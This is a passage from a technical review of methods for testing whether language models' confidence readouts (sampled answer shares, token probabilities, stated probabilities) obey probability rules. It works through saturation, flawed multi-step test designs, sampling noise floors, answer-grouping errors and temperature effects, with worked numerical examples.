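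Suppose that 8 of 16 replies to the full question agree (f = 0.50), 12 of 16 replies to the first step are correct (p = 0.75), and 14 of 16 replies to the second step agree (m = 0.875). Then p × m is 0.66, so these shares miss the product rule by 0.16. Monotonicity holds because 0.50 is less than 0.875.

In the main model, the sampled shares deviated from the product rule by 0.257 on average and violated monotonicity on 31.0% of questions. Token probabilities, which here are P(True), deviated from the product rule by about as much, 0.268, and stated probabilities by only 0.060. Matta and colleagues also report a monotonicity violation rate of 4.9% for stated and token probabilities together, but it is probably the rate for stated probabilities, because it appears next to the 0.060.

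On these figures, the stated probabilities look by far the most coherent, but they were a much worse guide than sampled shares to whether an answer was correct. On 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, Matta and colleagues sorted answers into 20 bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The root-mean-square difference was 0.251 for sampled shares and 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two readouts. The AUROC was 0.825 for sampled shares and 0.559 and 0.596 for the other two, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

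Sampled shares did worse when the wording changed. On ParaRel, a set of facts that each come in several phrasings, the share of the most common answer differed by 0.163 on average between two phrasings of the same question, compared with 0.025 for the stated or token probabilities. More generally, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that confidence methods with good calibration or discrimination often give unstable scores when the prompt changes, or else give scores that stay the same when the answer's meaning changes.

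Matta and colleagues say that incoherence can be attributed to a model's beliefs if the readout gives stable values for equivalent wordings and still breaks the rules. Sampled shares were not stable across equivalent wordings, so by this criterion the 31.0% cannot be attributed to the model's beliefs. The paper nevertheless calls the violations "model-level failures". Some of the difference between f and m could be the same wording effect that appeared with ParaRel, since the full question and its second step necessarily differ in wording.

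### Saturation

Saturation means that a readout's values cluster near 0 or 1. If a model states a probability of 1.0 for the full question and for both of its steps, the product rule holds exactly, because 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0, and monotonicity holds because the probabilities are equal. A model that wrote "1.0" after every answer, regardless of the question, would get a perfect score on both tests. Matta and colleagues attribute the low violation figures for stated probabilities to saturation, which seems right because these probabilities barely separated correct from incorrect answers.

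A saturated readout can pass a test on a full answer and its two steps, since it is coherent to be certain of all three, but it is incoherent to be certain of several rival answers to one question. Matta and colleagues added up each readout's values over the different answers the model gave to a SimpleQA question. The total should be 1, but it was off by 5.055 on average for stated probabilities and by 4.132 for token probabilities, so the totals averaged at least 5. Sampled shares always add up to 1, so their error of zero on this test is not evidence of coherence. For the other two readouts, the test usefully complements the MuSiQue tests because a readout cannot pass it by being certain of everything.

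Token probabilities also clustered near 0 and 1, yet they missed the product rule by 0.268 on average. A readout that returns only 0 and 1 misses the rule by either 0 or 1 on each question, so an average of 0.268 would mean a miss of 1 on about 27% of questions. For example, the readout might give nearly 0 to the correct first answer and nearly 1 to the answer to the full question. Saturation therefore guarantees a pass only if all the values are near 0 or all are near 1.

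Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, got no SimpleQA questions right. Its stated probabilities had a calibration error of exactly 0, but their total over its answers was off by exactly 1 on every question. The model probably gave every answer a probability of 0. That would make it perfectly calibrated, since every answer was wrong, but its probabilities would add up to 0 instead of 1.

The share of sampled replies that give a particular answer can also be at or near 0% or 100%. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each and had a judge group the replies into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They chose questions that were high-stakes or had clear-cut answers, so that replies would not vary merely because a question was ambiguous or a model was indifferent between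 the options. The entropy over positions averaged 0.06 for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 0.20 for a question on which one reply out of 20 differs from the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

If someone linked questions of this kind and checked the product rule, these models would mostly pass because nearly every share is 1. The sampled shares in the MuSiQue test are spread across the whole range from 0 to 1 because the questions are hard for the models tested. A low violation rate from sampling therefore deserves as much suspicion as one from stated probabilities. In either case, the first thing to check is how many values lie strictly between 0 and 1.

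Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow material, such as insecure code. These models' replies were much more scattered. When asked who it was, the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 replies. For models like these, the share of replies giving each answer is hard to interpret as one speaker's degree of belief in that answer, even for a single question.

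### Other models and interventions

Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on nine more models, with 200 questions per task. Five of these models have results for MuSiQue. The paper gives a standard error for each violation rate. The standard error of a rate r measured on n questions is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, so solving for n gives the number of questions behind each rate. The table lists these inferred counts, the average miss on the product rule, and the average spread in shares across different wordings of a ParaRel question.

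| Model | Monotonicity violations (inferred count) | Product-rule gap | Spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.3% (2 of 14) | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.0% (14 of 35) | 0.244 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% (11 of 39) | 0.286 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5% (9 of 40) | 0.273 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.7% (9 of 38) | 0.247 | 0.584 |

No model had usable answers to more than a fifth of the 200 questions. The paper excludes refusals and replies that ran out of space, but it doesn't explain why so few questions remained. The lowest violation rate in the table, 2 in 14 questions, has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 40%, and the highest, 14 in 35, has one of about 26% to 56%. These intervals overlap, so even the difference between these two rates may be due to chance. The table does support the conclusion that the main model's 31.0% rate is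 not peculiar to that model. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was among the strongest available when the paper came out.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of size. According to its results section, smaller models are more sensitive to rewording, but according to its discussion, sensitivity grows with size within the Llama family. The appendix supports the discussion, where the spread rises from 0.252 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.625 in the 70-billion one. According to a figure caption, structural consistency also improves with scale, but the three Llama models in the table have violation rates of 14%, 40% and 28% in order of size, which shows no trend.

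The main text and the appendix also disagree on the number of ParaRel facts. The main text describes 1,500 facts with two wordings each, and the appendix describes 214 prompts covering 35 facts, or about six wordings per fact. The largest difference among six wordings will usually exceed the difference between two, which may be why the spreads in the table are so much larger than the main model's 0.163.

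A more important disagreement is over which sub-question the researchers used. The main text and the theoretical appendix define both MuSiQue tests with the second step, but the data appendix says both tests compared the full question with a version containing only the first step. The second step is more likely, because the product rule requires it and the discussion of results refers to it. If the monotonicity test did use the first step, it would wrongly count some consistent probabilities as violations. In the Magritte example, a model that gives Belgium 0.6 and France 0.3 should give the euro 0.9, but the test would count this as a violation because 0.9 is higher than 0.6.

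Matta and colleagues also studied two interventions, one of which was preference training. They compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia had trained further with RLHF. Nemotron's sampled shares had a lower calibration error (0.325, against 0.365 for the baseline) and a lower AUROC (0.498 against 0.591), and its product-rule gap was 15% larger. The baseline figures are identical to those the appendix lists for Llama 3.3 70B, so it is unclear which model they belong to. If the baseline gap was the 0.286 in the table, a 15% increase is about 0.04, or roughly one standard error for 39 questions with the spread the paper reports. That is too little to show that preference training makes a model less coherent.

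The second intervention added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of Llama 3 8B. The calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and the product-rule gap from 0.244 to 0.144. Sensitivity to rewording hardly changed (0.498 to 0.488). The detailed results differ from the abstract's summary, which states that the two interventions improve usefulness (calibration and discrimination) without restoring coherence, and that measures which reduce calibration error leave structural violations unchanged. Preference training reduced discrimination to chance, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the product-rule gap by 41%.

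In a last experiment, Matta and colleagues varied the number of replies per question. When they increased it from 4 to 16, the calibration error fell from 0.436 to 0.339, while the spread across wordings rose from 0.438 to 0.508. They conclude that the structural violations come from the models and not from sampling noise. But they report this comparison only for rewording, which they classify separately from the structural rules, so it doesn't show how much of the 31.0% or the 0.257 is noise.

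### A coherent model that fails the test

The MuSiQue test also has a problem that sampling more replies could not solve. Matta and colleagues do not discuss it, and the analysis here is this report's own.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" The person was born in Burkina Faso, whose capital is Ouagadougou. When asked for the country of birth, a model gives France a probability of 0.95 and Burkina Faso 0.05. When asked for each country's capital, it gives Paris a probability of 1 for France and Ouagadougou 0.6 for Burkina Faso. For the full question, it should therefore give Paris 0.95, Ouagadougou 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and other cities in Burkina Faso the remaining 0.02. All of these numbers come from one probability distribution, so the model is coherent, and we can suppose that the share of samples giving each answer exactly matches the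 model's probability for it.

The test sets f = 0.95, the share of "Paris" answers. It then supplies the correct first answer, Burkina Faso, and sets m = 0.60, the share of "Ouagadougou" answers. Because 0.95 is greater than 0.60, it records a monotonicity violation. For the product rule, it takes p = 0.05, the share of "Burkina Faso" answers, and compares 0.95 with 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The gap of 0.92 is close to the largest possible, even though the model's only error is about where the person was born.

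The mistake is the claim that answering the full question correctly entails answering the second step correctly. This is true of the actual correct answers, since if the answer to the full question is Ouagadougou, so is the answer to the second step. But f measures the model's confidence in its own answer, Paris. If Paris is right, the person was born in France, which implies nothing about whether Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. One event isn't a subset of the other, so monotonicity doesn't apply. The product rule fails for the same reason, because it multiplies the probabilities along one chain of answers and compares the result with the probability of a different chain's conclusion.

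We can work out what the three numbers do imply. The sum over intermediate answers makes p × m the least that f can be. The worlds in which the correct first answer is false have a total probability of 1 − p and can add anything from 0 to that amount, so

p × m ≤ f ≤ p × m + (1 − p)

In the Burkina Faso example, f can be anything from 0.03 to 0.98, and the observed 0.95 is within that range. The range shrinks to a single value only when p = 1, meaning the model assigns all its probability to the correct first answer. The product rule and monotonicity, in the form Matta and colleagues use, hold only in that case. As p falls, the test provides less evidence about coherence.

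The bounds also show that the monotonicity test can miss real violations. In the example with 16 replies per question, f was 0.50, p was 0.75 and m was 0.875. These shares pass the monotonicity test, but they are incoherent because f should have been at least 0.66. The model's factual errors can't explain this result, though sampling noise might. The original study already collected f, p and m for every question, so its data could be rescored with these bounds without new sampling.

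Wrong first answers could give a coherent model averages close to the reported ones, so averages of this size do not prove incoherence. If a coherent model met the Burkina Faso situation in 28 of every 100 questions and satisfied both rules exactly in the rest, its average product-rule gap would be 0.258 and its violation rate 28%. The published figures for the main model are 0.257 and 31.0%. But the reported violations probably do not all have this extreme form. Such a mixture of very large gaps and zeros would have a standard deviation of 0.41, while Matta and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.34 for the other five models, so many of the gaps must be of moderate size. A coherent model can also produce moderate gaps if p is well below 1, so only the rescoring would show how much of the reported incoherence comes from wrong first answers.

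The same problem affects the interventions. If step-by-step reasoning helps a model find the correct first answer, p rises and the range of allowed values of f narrows around p × m. The product-rule gap can then fall by 41% because the model's first answers are more accurate, even if its answers are no more consistent with one another.

A related problem arises when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model wrongly identifies a company's founder as someone who married once, when the actual founder married three times. The model gives the same name every time it is asked for the spouse of the company's founder. Once it is told who the founder really was, it may divide its answers among three correct names. The largest share then falls from 1 to about a third, and the test records a violation. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*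 (2026) reports this kind of effect in Llama 3.1 70B. As the number of correct answers to a question rose, accuracy increased but most confidence measures fell. Matta and colleagues assume each question has a single correct class, so their test relies on MuSiQue containing few questions with several right answers.

### Valid versions of the test

One valid test would ask for both answers at once, such as "In which country was this person born, and what is its capital?" The judge then groups replies by the pair of answers. The share of the pair (France, Paris) should equal the share of "France" when the first question is asked alone, multiplied by the share of "Paris" when the prompt says that the person was born in France. In the example, 0.95 = 0.95 × 1. Because the test uses the model's own first answer, that answer need not be true. The shares of all pairs ending in "Paris" should also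 add up to the share of "Paris" in replies to the original question.

Asking for both answers makes the model write down the country before the capital, which might change its answer if it would otherwise have guessed the capital directly. A mismatch would still show that the sampled shares for the two prompts cannot both be read as credences, but it might come from the extra reasoning rather than from contradictory beliefs.

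The alternative is to leave the original question unchanged and go through every intermediate answer. After sampling the first step, the researcher asks the second-step question once for each country that came up, multiplies the probabilities from the two steps, and adds the products. With 16 replies, a country with a probability of 0.05 has a 44% chance of never coming up, so the sum may omit some of the probability.

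A simpler procedure gives the same weighted sum on average, without a list of the intermediate answers. A researcher samples one answer to the first step, inserts it into the second question, samples one answer to that, and repeats the sequence many times. The second prompt should also include the first question. The shares of the final answers estimate the weighted sum, and the researcher can compare them directly with the shares for the original question. Sixteen rounds would take 32 calls to the model.

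### Comparing direct and composed answers

Several studies compare a direct answer with one built from the model's own intermediate answers, though most use a single answer of each kind. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines compositional consistency as the requirement that a model's final answer stay the same when its own answers replace the intermediate steps. Variants of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did poorly on it across a range of tasks.

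Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, applied the idea to twelve models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model a whole question, such as "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", then asked its steps one at a time, inserting each answer into the next question. They scored how well the two final answers agreed. People had written the steps in advance. MuSiQue was one of the four sets of questions, so the study overlaps with the test by Matta and colleagues, but it doesn't depend on correct first answers.

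Across the twelve models, the agreement score correlated strongly with accuracy on all four sets, with coefficients from 0.86 to 0.94. Agreement among ten sampled replies did as well on two of the sets but reached only 0.43 on MuSiQue and 0.46 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps. P(True) had no significant correlation with accuracy on any set. Bottman and colleagues say sampling is weaker because a confidently wrong model varies its answers as little as a confidently right one. Comparing direct and composed answers also predicted correctness on individual questions across 24,624 pairs of model and question, even after the researchers accounted for agreement among samples and the entropy over meanings.

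This is good evidence that direct and composed answers conflict often enough to be informative, and that linked questions reveal something that the shares for a single question don't. But these comparisons use each model's top answers, obtained at temperature 0, which can conflict even when the underlying probabilities are coherent. Suppose someone thinks Magritte's native country is Switzerland with probability 0.4, Belgium with probability 0.3 and France with probability 0.3. Asked directly for the country's currency, this person should say the euro, which has a probability of 0.6. But if they choose the most likely answer at each step, they will say Switzerland and then the Swiss franc. Such a conflict can't happen when one intermediate answer has a probability above 0.5 and the person is certain of what follows from it, so these cases should be less common than the false alarms in the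 MuSiQue test. Repeating both procedures at a normal temperature and comparing the shares would avoid this problem altogether.

A larger literature measures how often models know every step and still get the full question wrong, a rate known as the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found gaps of 20% to 100% in one model, depending on the task. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. Reasoning helped to varying degrees. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combined a common-sense step with an arithmetic step and found an average accuracy of 51% on the full questions, 29 percentage points below accuracy on the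 separate steps. Reasoning models did no better than others in that study.

These failures are relevant because a wrong first answer cannot explain them. If a model always gives the correct first answer and, given that, always gives the correct second answer, then the lower bound p × m is 1, and any failure on the full question would be incoherent. The published gaps don't quite establish incoherence, because the studies count each step as solved or unsolved and do not report how often sampled replies are correct. A model that answers each step correctly 70% of the time would often solve both when tested on them separately, yet coherence only requires it to solve the full question at least 49% of the time. Gaps as large as 72% would be hard to explain this way if the models gave the same answer to each separate step nearly every time, which repeated sampling could check.

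### Pairs of unrelated problems

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, did measure shares of correct answers on linked questions, but with a different kind of link. They grouped 500 competition-style mathematics problems into 250 pairs, each combining two subjects, such as algebra and geometry. Ten reasoning models answered each problem alone and each pair in a single prompt, eight times each. The share of correct replies to a pair should be the product of the shares for its two problems. For instance, a model that solves one problem 80% of the time and the other 70% of the time should get both right 56% of the time.

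They compared logarithms of the shares, which turns the product into a sum, and divided the total deviation by the total size of the predicted logarithms. A score of 0 would mean perfect agreement, and a score of 1 would mean that the typical deviation is as large as the predicted logarithm. In the example, a deviation that large would make the pair's share 0.31 or 1 where the rule predicts 0.56. The ten models scored between 0.694 and 2.368. These are large deviations, but with eight replies many shares are probably exactly 0, whose logarithm is infinite, and the value substituted for it could affect the scores considerably.

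In this design, the model's factual errors don't invalidate the comparison, because each share refers to the same correct answer in both prompts. But the product rule needs two other assumptions. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states them for the same pairs of problems. The model must be as likely to solve each problem in the pair as it is to solve it alone, and success on one must be independent of success on the other within a single reply. Neither assumption is a law of probability, so a model that loses track halfway through a long reply, or runs out of space before it reaches the second problem, can violate the first without holding incoherent beliefs about algebra and geometry. In the paper's experiments, both answers in a joint reply had to fit within a single limit of 10,240 tokens.

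They also found that the surrounding text had a large effect, even though the second problem never depended on the first. Across four models from the DeepSeek family, success on the second problem was 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing about the first problem, 57.2% when it contained the first problem's answer, and 58.3% when it contained the reasoning as well. The prompts also differed in their instructions, and success meant at least one correct answer among several attempts, so the 21-point difference is not a precise measure of how much the added answer helped. It does show that a problem's success rate with one prompt may not hold with another.

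Counting success over several attempts can also make the product rule appear to fail when it holds. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, independently, it solves both in a given run with probability 0.25, and it solves both in the same run at least once in two runs with probability 0.44. It solves each problem at least once in two runs with probability 0.75, and the product of these two probabilities is 0.56. The product is higher because it includes cases where the model solves one problem in the first run and the other in the second. A test of the product rule should therefore use the share of correct replies, not the chance of at least one correct reply over several attempts.

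The monotonicity results by Zhang and colleagues are more favourable. They built 40 series of questions in which each version repeats an operation, such as an update to a matrix, one more time than the last, up to 30 times. Accuracy averaged over the series fell with the number of steps in every model, with overall rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. However, the averages could hide many individual cases in which accuracy rose with an added step, and the versions are related by difficulty rather than strict entailment.

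*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) also used repeated sampling, along with true-or-false judgments and stated confidence, to assess the parts of answer options joined by "and" or "or". A forced choice between paired alternatives identified correct options best. The study did not check whether the probability of a conjunction stayed within the limits set by the probabilities of its parts. That test would be simpler than one using MuSiQue because no intermediate answer has to be filled in.

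## How much incoherence sampling and grouping produce by themselves

Even a perfectly coherent model would fail some of these tests, because 16 replies give only a rough estimate of the probability behind them. A fair coin tossed 16 times lands heads exactly eight times only about 20% of the time. The noise floor of a test is the size of violation that a perfectly coherent system would show through measurement noise alone. Matta and colleagues do not report one for their tests, so the calculations in this section are our own unless we name a source. Unless we say otherwise, we assume that replies are independent, that the grouping is perfect, and that a model's true shares, meaning those we would get from unlimited sampling, match its credences exactly.

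### Chance violations with 16 replies

Suppose a model's true share is 0.8 on both a full question and its second step, which monotonicity allows. With 16 replies to each, the full question still gets a strictly higher share than the step 41% of the time, and the test counts this as a violation. If the true shares are 0.7 for the full question and 0.8 for the step, the model satisfies the rule by 0.1, but the full question still gets the higher share 19% of the time.

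| True share, full question | True share, second step | Chance of a recorded violation, 16 replies each | 64 replies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 32% | 42% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 41% | 46% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 19% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 7% | under 1% |

Sampling more replies makes chance reversals rarer when the true shares differ. When the true shares are equal, it makes them more common, because ties become rarer and the reversal rate rises towards 50%. Counting only large reversals is more informative than counting all of them, because chance rarely produces large ones. If both true shares are 0.8, the full question's count exceeds the second step's by five or more replies out of 16 (a difference of at least 0.31) only about 2% of the time.

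A negation pair's incoherence is the distance between the sum of its two "yes" shares and 1. If both true shares are 0.5 and each question gets n replies, sampling alone produces an average distance of about 1/√(πn). That is 0.14 for 16 replies and 0.06 for 100, and reducing it to 0.03 takes about 350 replies per question. Testing more pairs with 16 replies per question does not reduce the expected distance, but only brings the measured average closer to 0.14.

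The floor also depends on how confident the model is. With true shares of 0.9 and 0.1, 16 replies give an average gap of 0.08 instead of 0.14, so if two models are both coherent, the more confident one will look more coherent. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) deals with a related problem by comparing two systems only on statements to which they gave probabilities within 0.10 of each other.

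Tests that use the share of the most common answer, as the MuSiQue tests do, have a further bias, because which answer is most common in a sample depends partly on chance. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the larger share in 16 replies averages 0.60. The bias is greater when the answers are more scattered, so it tends to inflate the share more on hard questions than on easy ones.

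Small samples also miss rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the entropy over meanings was lower on average when computed from ten replies than from 100. The paper draws on a method that ecologists use for unseen species, which estimates the total probability of unseen meanings by dividing the number of meanings that appear exactly once by the number of replies. In the earlier example with eleven replies for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne, that estimate is 1/16, or about 0.06. A share of 0 for another city is therefore compatible with a few "yes" replies when the model is asked about that city directly.

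### The published figures against chance

The 31.0% violation rate that Matta and colleagues report for their main model lies between the rates expected from chance alone when the true difference is 0 and when it is 0.1. A coherent model with true shares of 0.75 and 0.80 on every question would have a 29% violation rate, so the reported rate alone can't show that the model breaks the rule. Some of the violations may still be real, because chance produces few or none on questions where the second step is much easier or where the model gives the same answer every time, but the paper doesn't list the shares question by question.

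The average product-rule gap of 0.257 is harder to explain by sampling noise. If a model satisfies the product rule exactly, sampling 16 replies per question should produce an average gap of at most about 0.15, whatever the true shares are. Excluding refusals and cut-off replies raises this limit, but it would reach 0.257 only if about five usable replies were left per question. So something else probably contributes, such as the wrong first answers discussed in the previous section.

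Sampling noise may explain more of the reported sensitivity to wording. Two samples of 16 replies to the same prompt would differ by 0.11 on average if the true share were 0.8, and by 0.14 if it were 0.5. The main model's shares differed by 0.163 between two phrasings. Stated probabilities varied much less, but Matta and colleagues collected them at temperature 0, which removes much of the noise, so the comparison favours stated probabilities.

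Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't the explanation because the spread across wordings grew when the number of replies rose from 4 to 16. They don't base this argument on the product rule or monotonicity. The growth may come from bias in the largest share, meaning the fraction of replies that give the most common answer. With four replies, this share can never be below 0.25. Suppose one wording always draws the same answer, while another draws ten different answers equally often. The largest share is 1 for the first wording, and for the second it averages 0.38 with four replies and 0.23 with 16. The spread between the wordings therefore grows from 0.62 to 0.77 as the bias shrinks. Still, the growth suggests that the wording effects in those models are real, since a spread from noise alone would normally have shrunk.

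Even if the rate of monotonicity violations rose with the number of replies sampled, that would be weak evidence of incoherence. If the true share is 0.8 for both questions, chance alone raises the rate from 32% with four replies per question to 41% with 16.

### Errors in grouping

Suppose 12 of 16 replies name the same city, but the judge puts eight under "Canberra" and four under "Canberra, ACT". The largest share falls from 0.75 to 0.50. If this happens only on the second step, a model with a share of 0.75 on both questions appears to violate monotonicity by 0.25. If it happens only on the full question, it can hide a real violation. Merging two different answers has the opposite effects.

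Matta and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error, but they argue that grouping by an LLM judge is highly reliable on short factual questions, citing an audit that found about 94% accuracy. The audit comes from *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026). It tested an entailment classifier of the kind that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, not an LLM judge. Lamb and colleagues took 100 items from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and drew ten replies to each from Llama 3.1 8B. They had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 check that each group held only equivalent replies and that different groups differed in meaning, then reviewed Claude's verdicts by hand. If the 94% is the share of questions without a grouping error, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 97%.

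Most of the errors separated replies that all meant "I don't know". Matta and colleagues discard refusals, so this error should rarely affect them. But the audit does not show how accurate their judge is. They use a Qwen model, which must make any new label "as short and specific as possible". Because it sorts replies one at a time, which reply comes first may lead it to use finer classes for one question than for a linked one. Even with 94% accuracy on each question, a test that links three questions would contain at least one grouping error in about 17% of cases, if the errors are independent.

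McCabe and colleagues ran a harder audit and got lower figures. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 131 questions with several right answers, collected 100 replies to each from GPT-4o mini, and had a human annotator group the replies. Two entailment methods agreed with the annotator on 80% to 89% of pairs of replies, depending on the method and the kind of question. Where the annotator saw only one answer, every disagreement is a pair that the method wrongly separated. The method that used GPT-4o mini as its classifier wrongly separated 20% of these pairs. If the replies split off from the main group all form one other group, the main answer's share would be measured as 0.89 instead of 1.

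Some grouping errors are systematic, which is worse for a coherence test than random error. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment classifiers gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. If replies to a full question vary more in length than replies to its second step, these classifiers will more often put equivalent replies to the full question in separate groups, and repeating the test will reproduce the error.

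Grouping can also merge answers that differ in meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged on two sets of trivia questions, and 8% of those merges were clearly wrong. The problem is much worse for code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), an entailment classifier put all the replies in one class for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, although running the programs showed considerably more variety. The single class then gets a share of 1 for each of those prompts, so a coherence test on the shares would give nearly perfect but meaningless results.

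Graham and colleagues showed a judge all 20 replies to each question at once, which avoids the dependence on earlier labels. But they note that LLM judges can be sensitive to the order of the replies and tend to favour longer ones.

### Discarded refusals

If 12 of 16 replies decline to answer and the other four all name Canberra, discarding the refusals gives Canberra a share of 1.0. That share estimates the probability that the model says "Canberra" given that it answers. If a linked question draws no refusals, its share estimates an unconditional probability, so the rules of probability do not directly link the two shares.

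This can produce a monotonicity violation on its own. Suppose the model declines the full question 12 times and gives the same answer the other four times, but answers the second step all 16 times, with 14 replies agreeing. The shares are 1.0 for the full question and 0.875 for the second step. Models presumably decline harder questions more often, and the full question is usually harder, so this artefact will tend to raise the violation rate. Replies that run out of space have the same effect if models reason longer on harder questions.

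Four replies are also a very small sample. A model that names Canberra in 70% of the replies in which it answers will name it in all four in 24% of samples of four such replies.

Keeping the refusals in the denominator doesn't solve the problem either, because the shares of a statement and its negation would then add up to less than 1. It is safer to report each question's refusal rate and the range the share could take if the model had been made to answer. In the example, Canberra's share could be anything from 0.25 to 1. If that range overlaps with the values the linked question allows, the pair does not show incoherence.

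### Temperature

At temperature 0.5, the software squares each token's probability and rescales. On a yes/no question, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 become 0.69 and 0.31, which still sum to 1. A model that is coherent at temperature 1 therefore also passes a negation test at 0.5.

Lowering the sampling temperature can make a coherent model violate the product rule. Suppose a question has two independent steps, each with a 0.6 chance of the right answer. For simplicity, suppose also that each reply is a single token and that each step and the full question have only one wrong answer. At temperature 1, the right answer to the full question has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the wrong answer has probability 0.64. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.69 for each step but falls to 0.24 for the full question, which is half the 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48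 that the product rule requires.

The size of the error depends on how many different wrong answers are possible. If the four combinations of right and wrong steps lead to four different final answers, the right answer gets a probability of 0.48 at temperature 0.5 and the rule holds. The same would happen if the model wrote out both steps, because the software would sharpen each step separately.

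Monotonicity can fail too. Suppose the most common answer to the full question has probability 0.4, with ten wrong answers at 0.06 each, and the answer to the second step has probability 0.6, with one alternative at 0.4. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the 0.4 to 0.82 and the 0.6 to 0.69, so a coherent pair now violates monotonicity. The MuSiQue tests used temperature 0.5. Their main model reasons at length before it answers, so the effect on its final answers is hard to predict and could go in either direction.

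There is no agreed temperature at which shares should equal credences. Lamb and colleagues searched for the temperature at which answer-class shares best predicted correctness. Across three models and three question sets, the best values ranged from 1.09 to 2.41, which suggests that 0.5 is too low. But for Llama on Natural Questions, the Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.240 at temperature 0.5, 0.358 at 1 and 0.200 at the chosen value of 2. It's hard to see why the error should peak at 1, so I would not rely on the exact values. A coherence test could instead sample at several temperatures and check whether the violations disappear at any of them.

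### Correcting for noise

The most direct way to measure noise is to run the test twice. Li and colleagues do this for negation pairs. If s and n are the probabilities of "yes" for a statement and its negation in the first run, and s′ and n′ are those in the second, their noise floor is the average over all pairs of

|(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2

The true probabilities cancel in the subtractions, leaving only noise. The difference between two runs is √2 times as noisy as a single run, which is why the formula includes the division. The formula is exact if the noise follows a normal distribution and approximate otherwise. Li and colleagues applied it to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and found violations about five times as large as the floor. For sampled answers, each run would be a new set of 16 replies, grouped separately, so the floor would also include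 any random errors by the judge.

Simply subtracting the floor from the measured gap removes too much when the true gaps are large. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied whether small models change their stated probability of an event once the prompt adds payoffs and asks for a decision. They compared one probability from the decision prompt with the average of five from a prompt without payoffs. With temperature 0.7, these differ somewhat even if the model's belief stays the same. If σ_C is the spread of a single answer to the decision prompt and σ_A that of a single answer to the other, then

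floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute error. Independent errors add as squares, so Yamin and colleagues remove the floor in the same way:

excess = √(measured gap² − floor²)

They set the excess to zero when the floor is larger than the measured gap. If the true gap is 0.30 on every question and noise alone would give 0.14, the measured average is about 0.31. Plain subtraction leaves 0.17, while subtracting squares leaves 0.27, which is much closer to 0.30. Subtracting squares does worse than plain subtraction if a few questions have huge gaps and the rest have none. With a true gap of 1 on 10% of questions and 0 elsewhere, the true average is 0.10, but subtracting squares gives 0.18 and plain subtraction gives 0.09. Yamin and colleagues call their floor a reference and not a correction, because subtracting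 it cannot recover the true distortion.

Repeating the same prompts does not reveal how much of a gap comes from their wording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asks some of the linked questions in three wordings and keeps the sign of each gap. For each set of linked questions, let r̄ be the average of the three gaps and v their variance. The persistent gap is then

√(average of r̄² − average of v/3)

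with negative values under the root set to zero. The second term removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. Algebraically, this is the same as multiplying the gaps from different wordings in pairs and averaging the products. Gaps that fluctuate around zero have products that are positive about as often as negative and cancel out, whereas a gap that keeps its sign always gives positive products.

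Suppose one model's gaps on a typical pair of questions are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 in the three wordings, and another's are 0.375, −0.25 and −0.125. Both have an average absolute gap of 0.25, but the persistent gap is 0.25 for the first model and 0 for the second. The second model's answers are unstable but show no consistent contradiction. Potash found two real models with the same mean gap of 0.26 on a log-odds scale but persistent gaps of 0.11 and 0.28.

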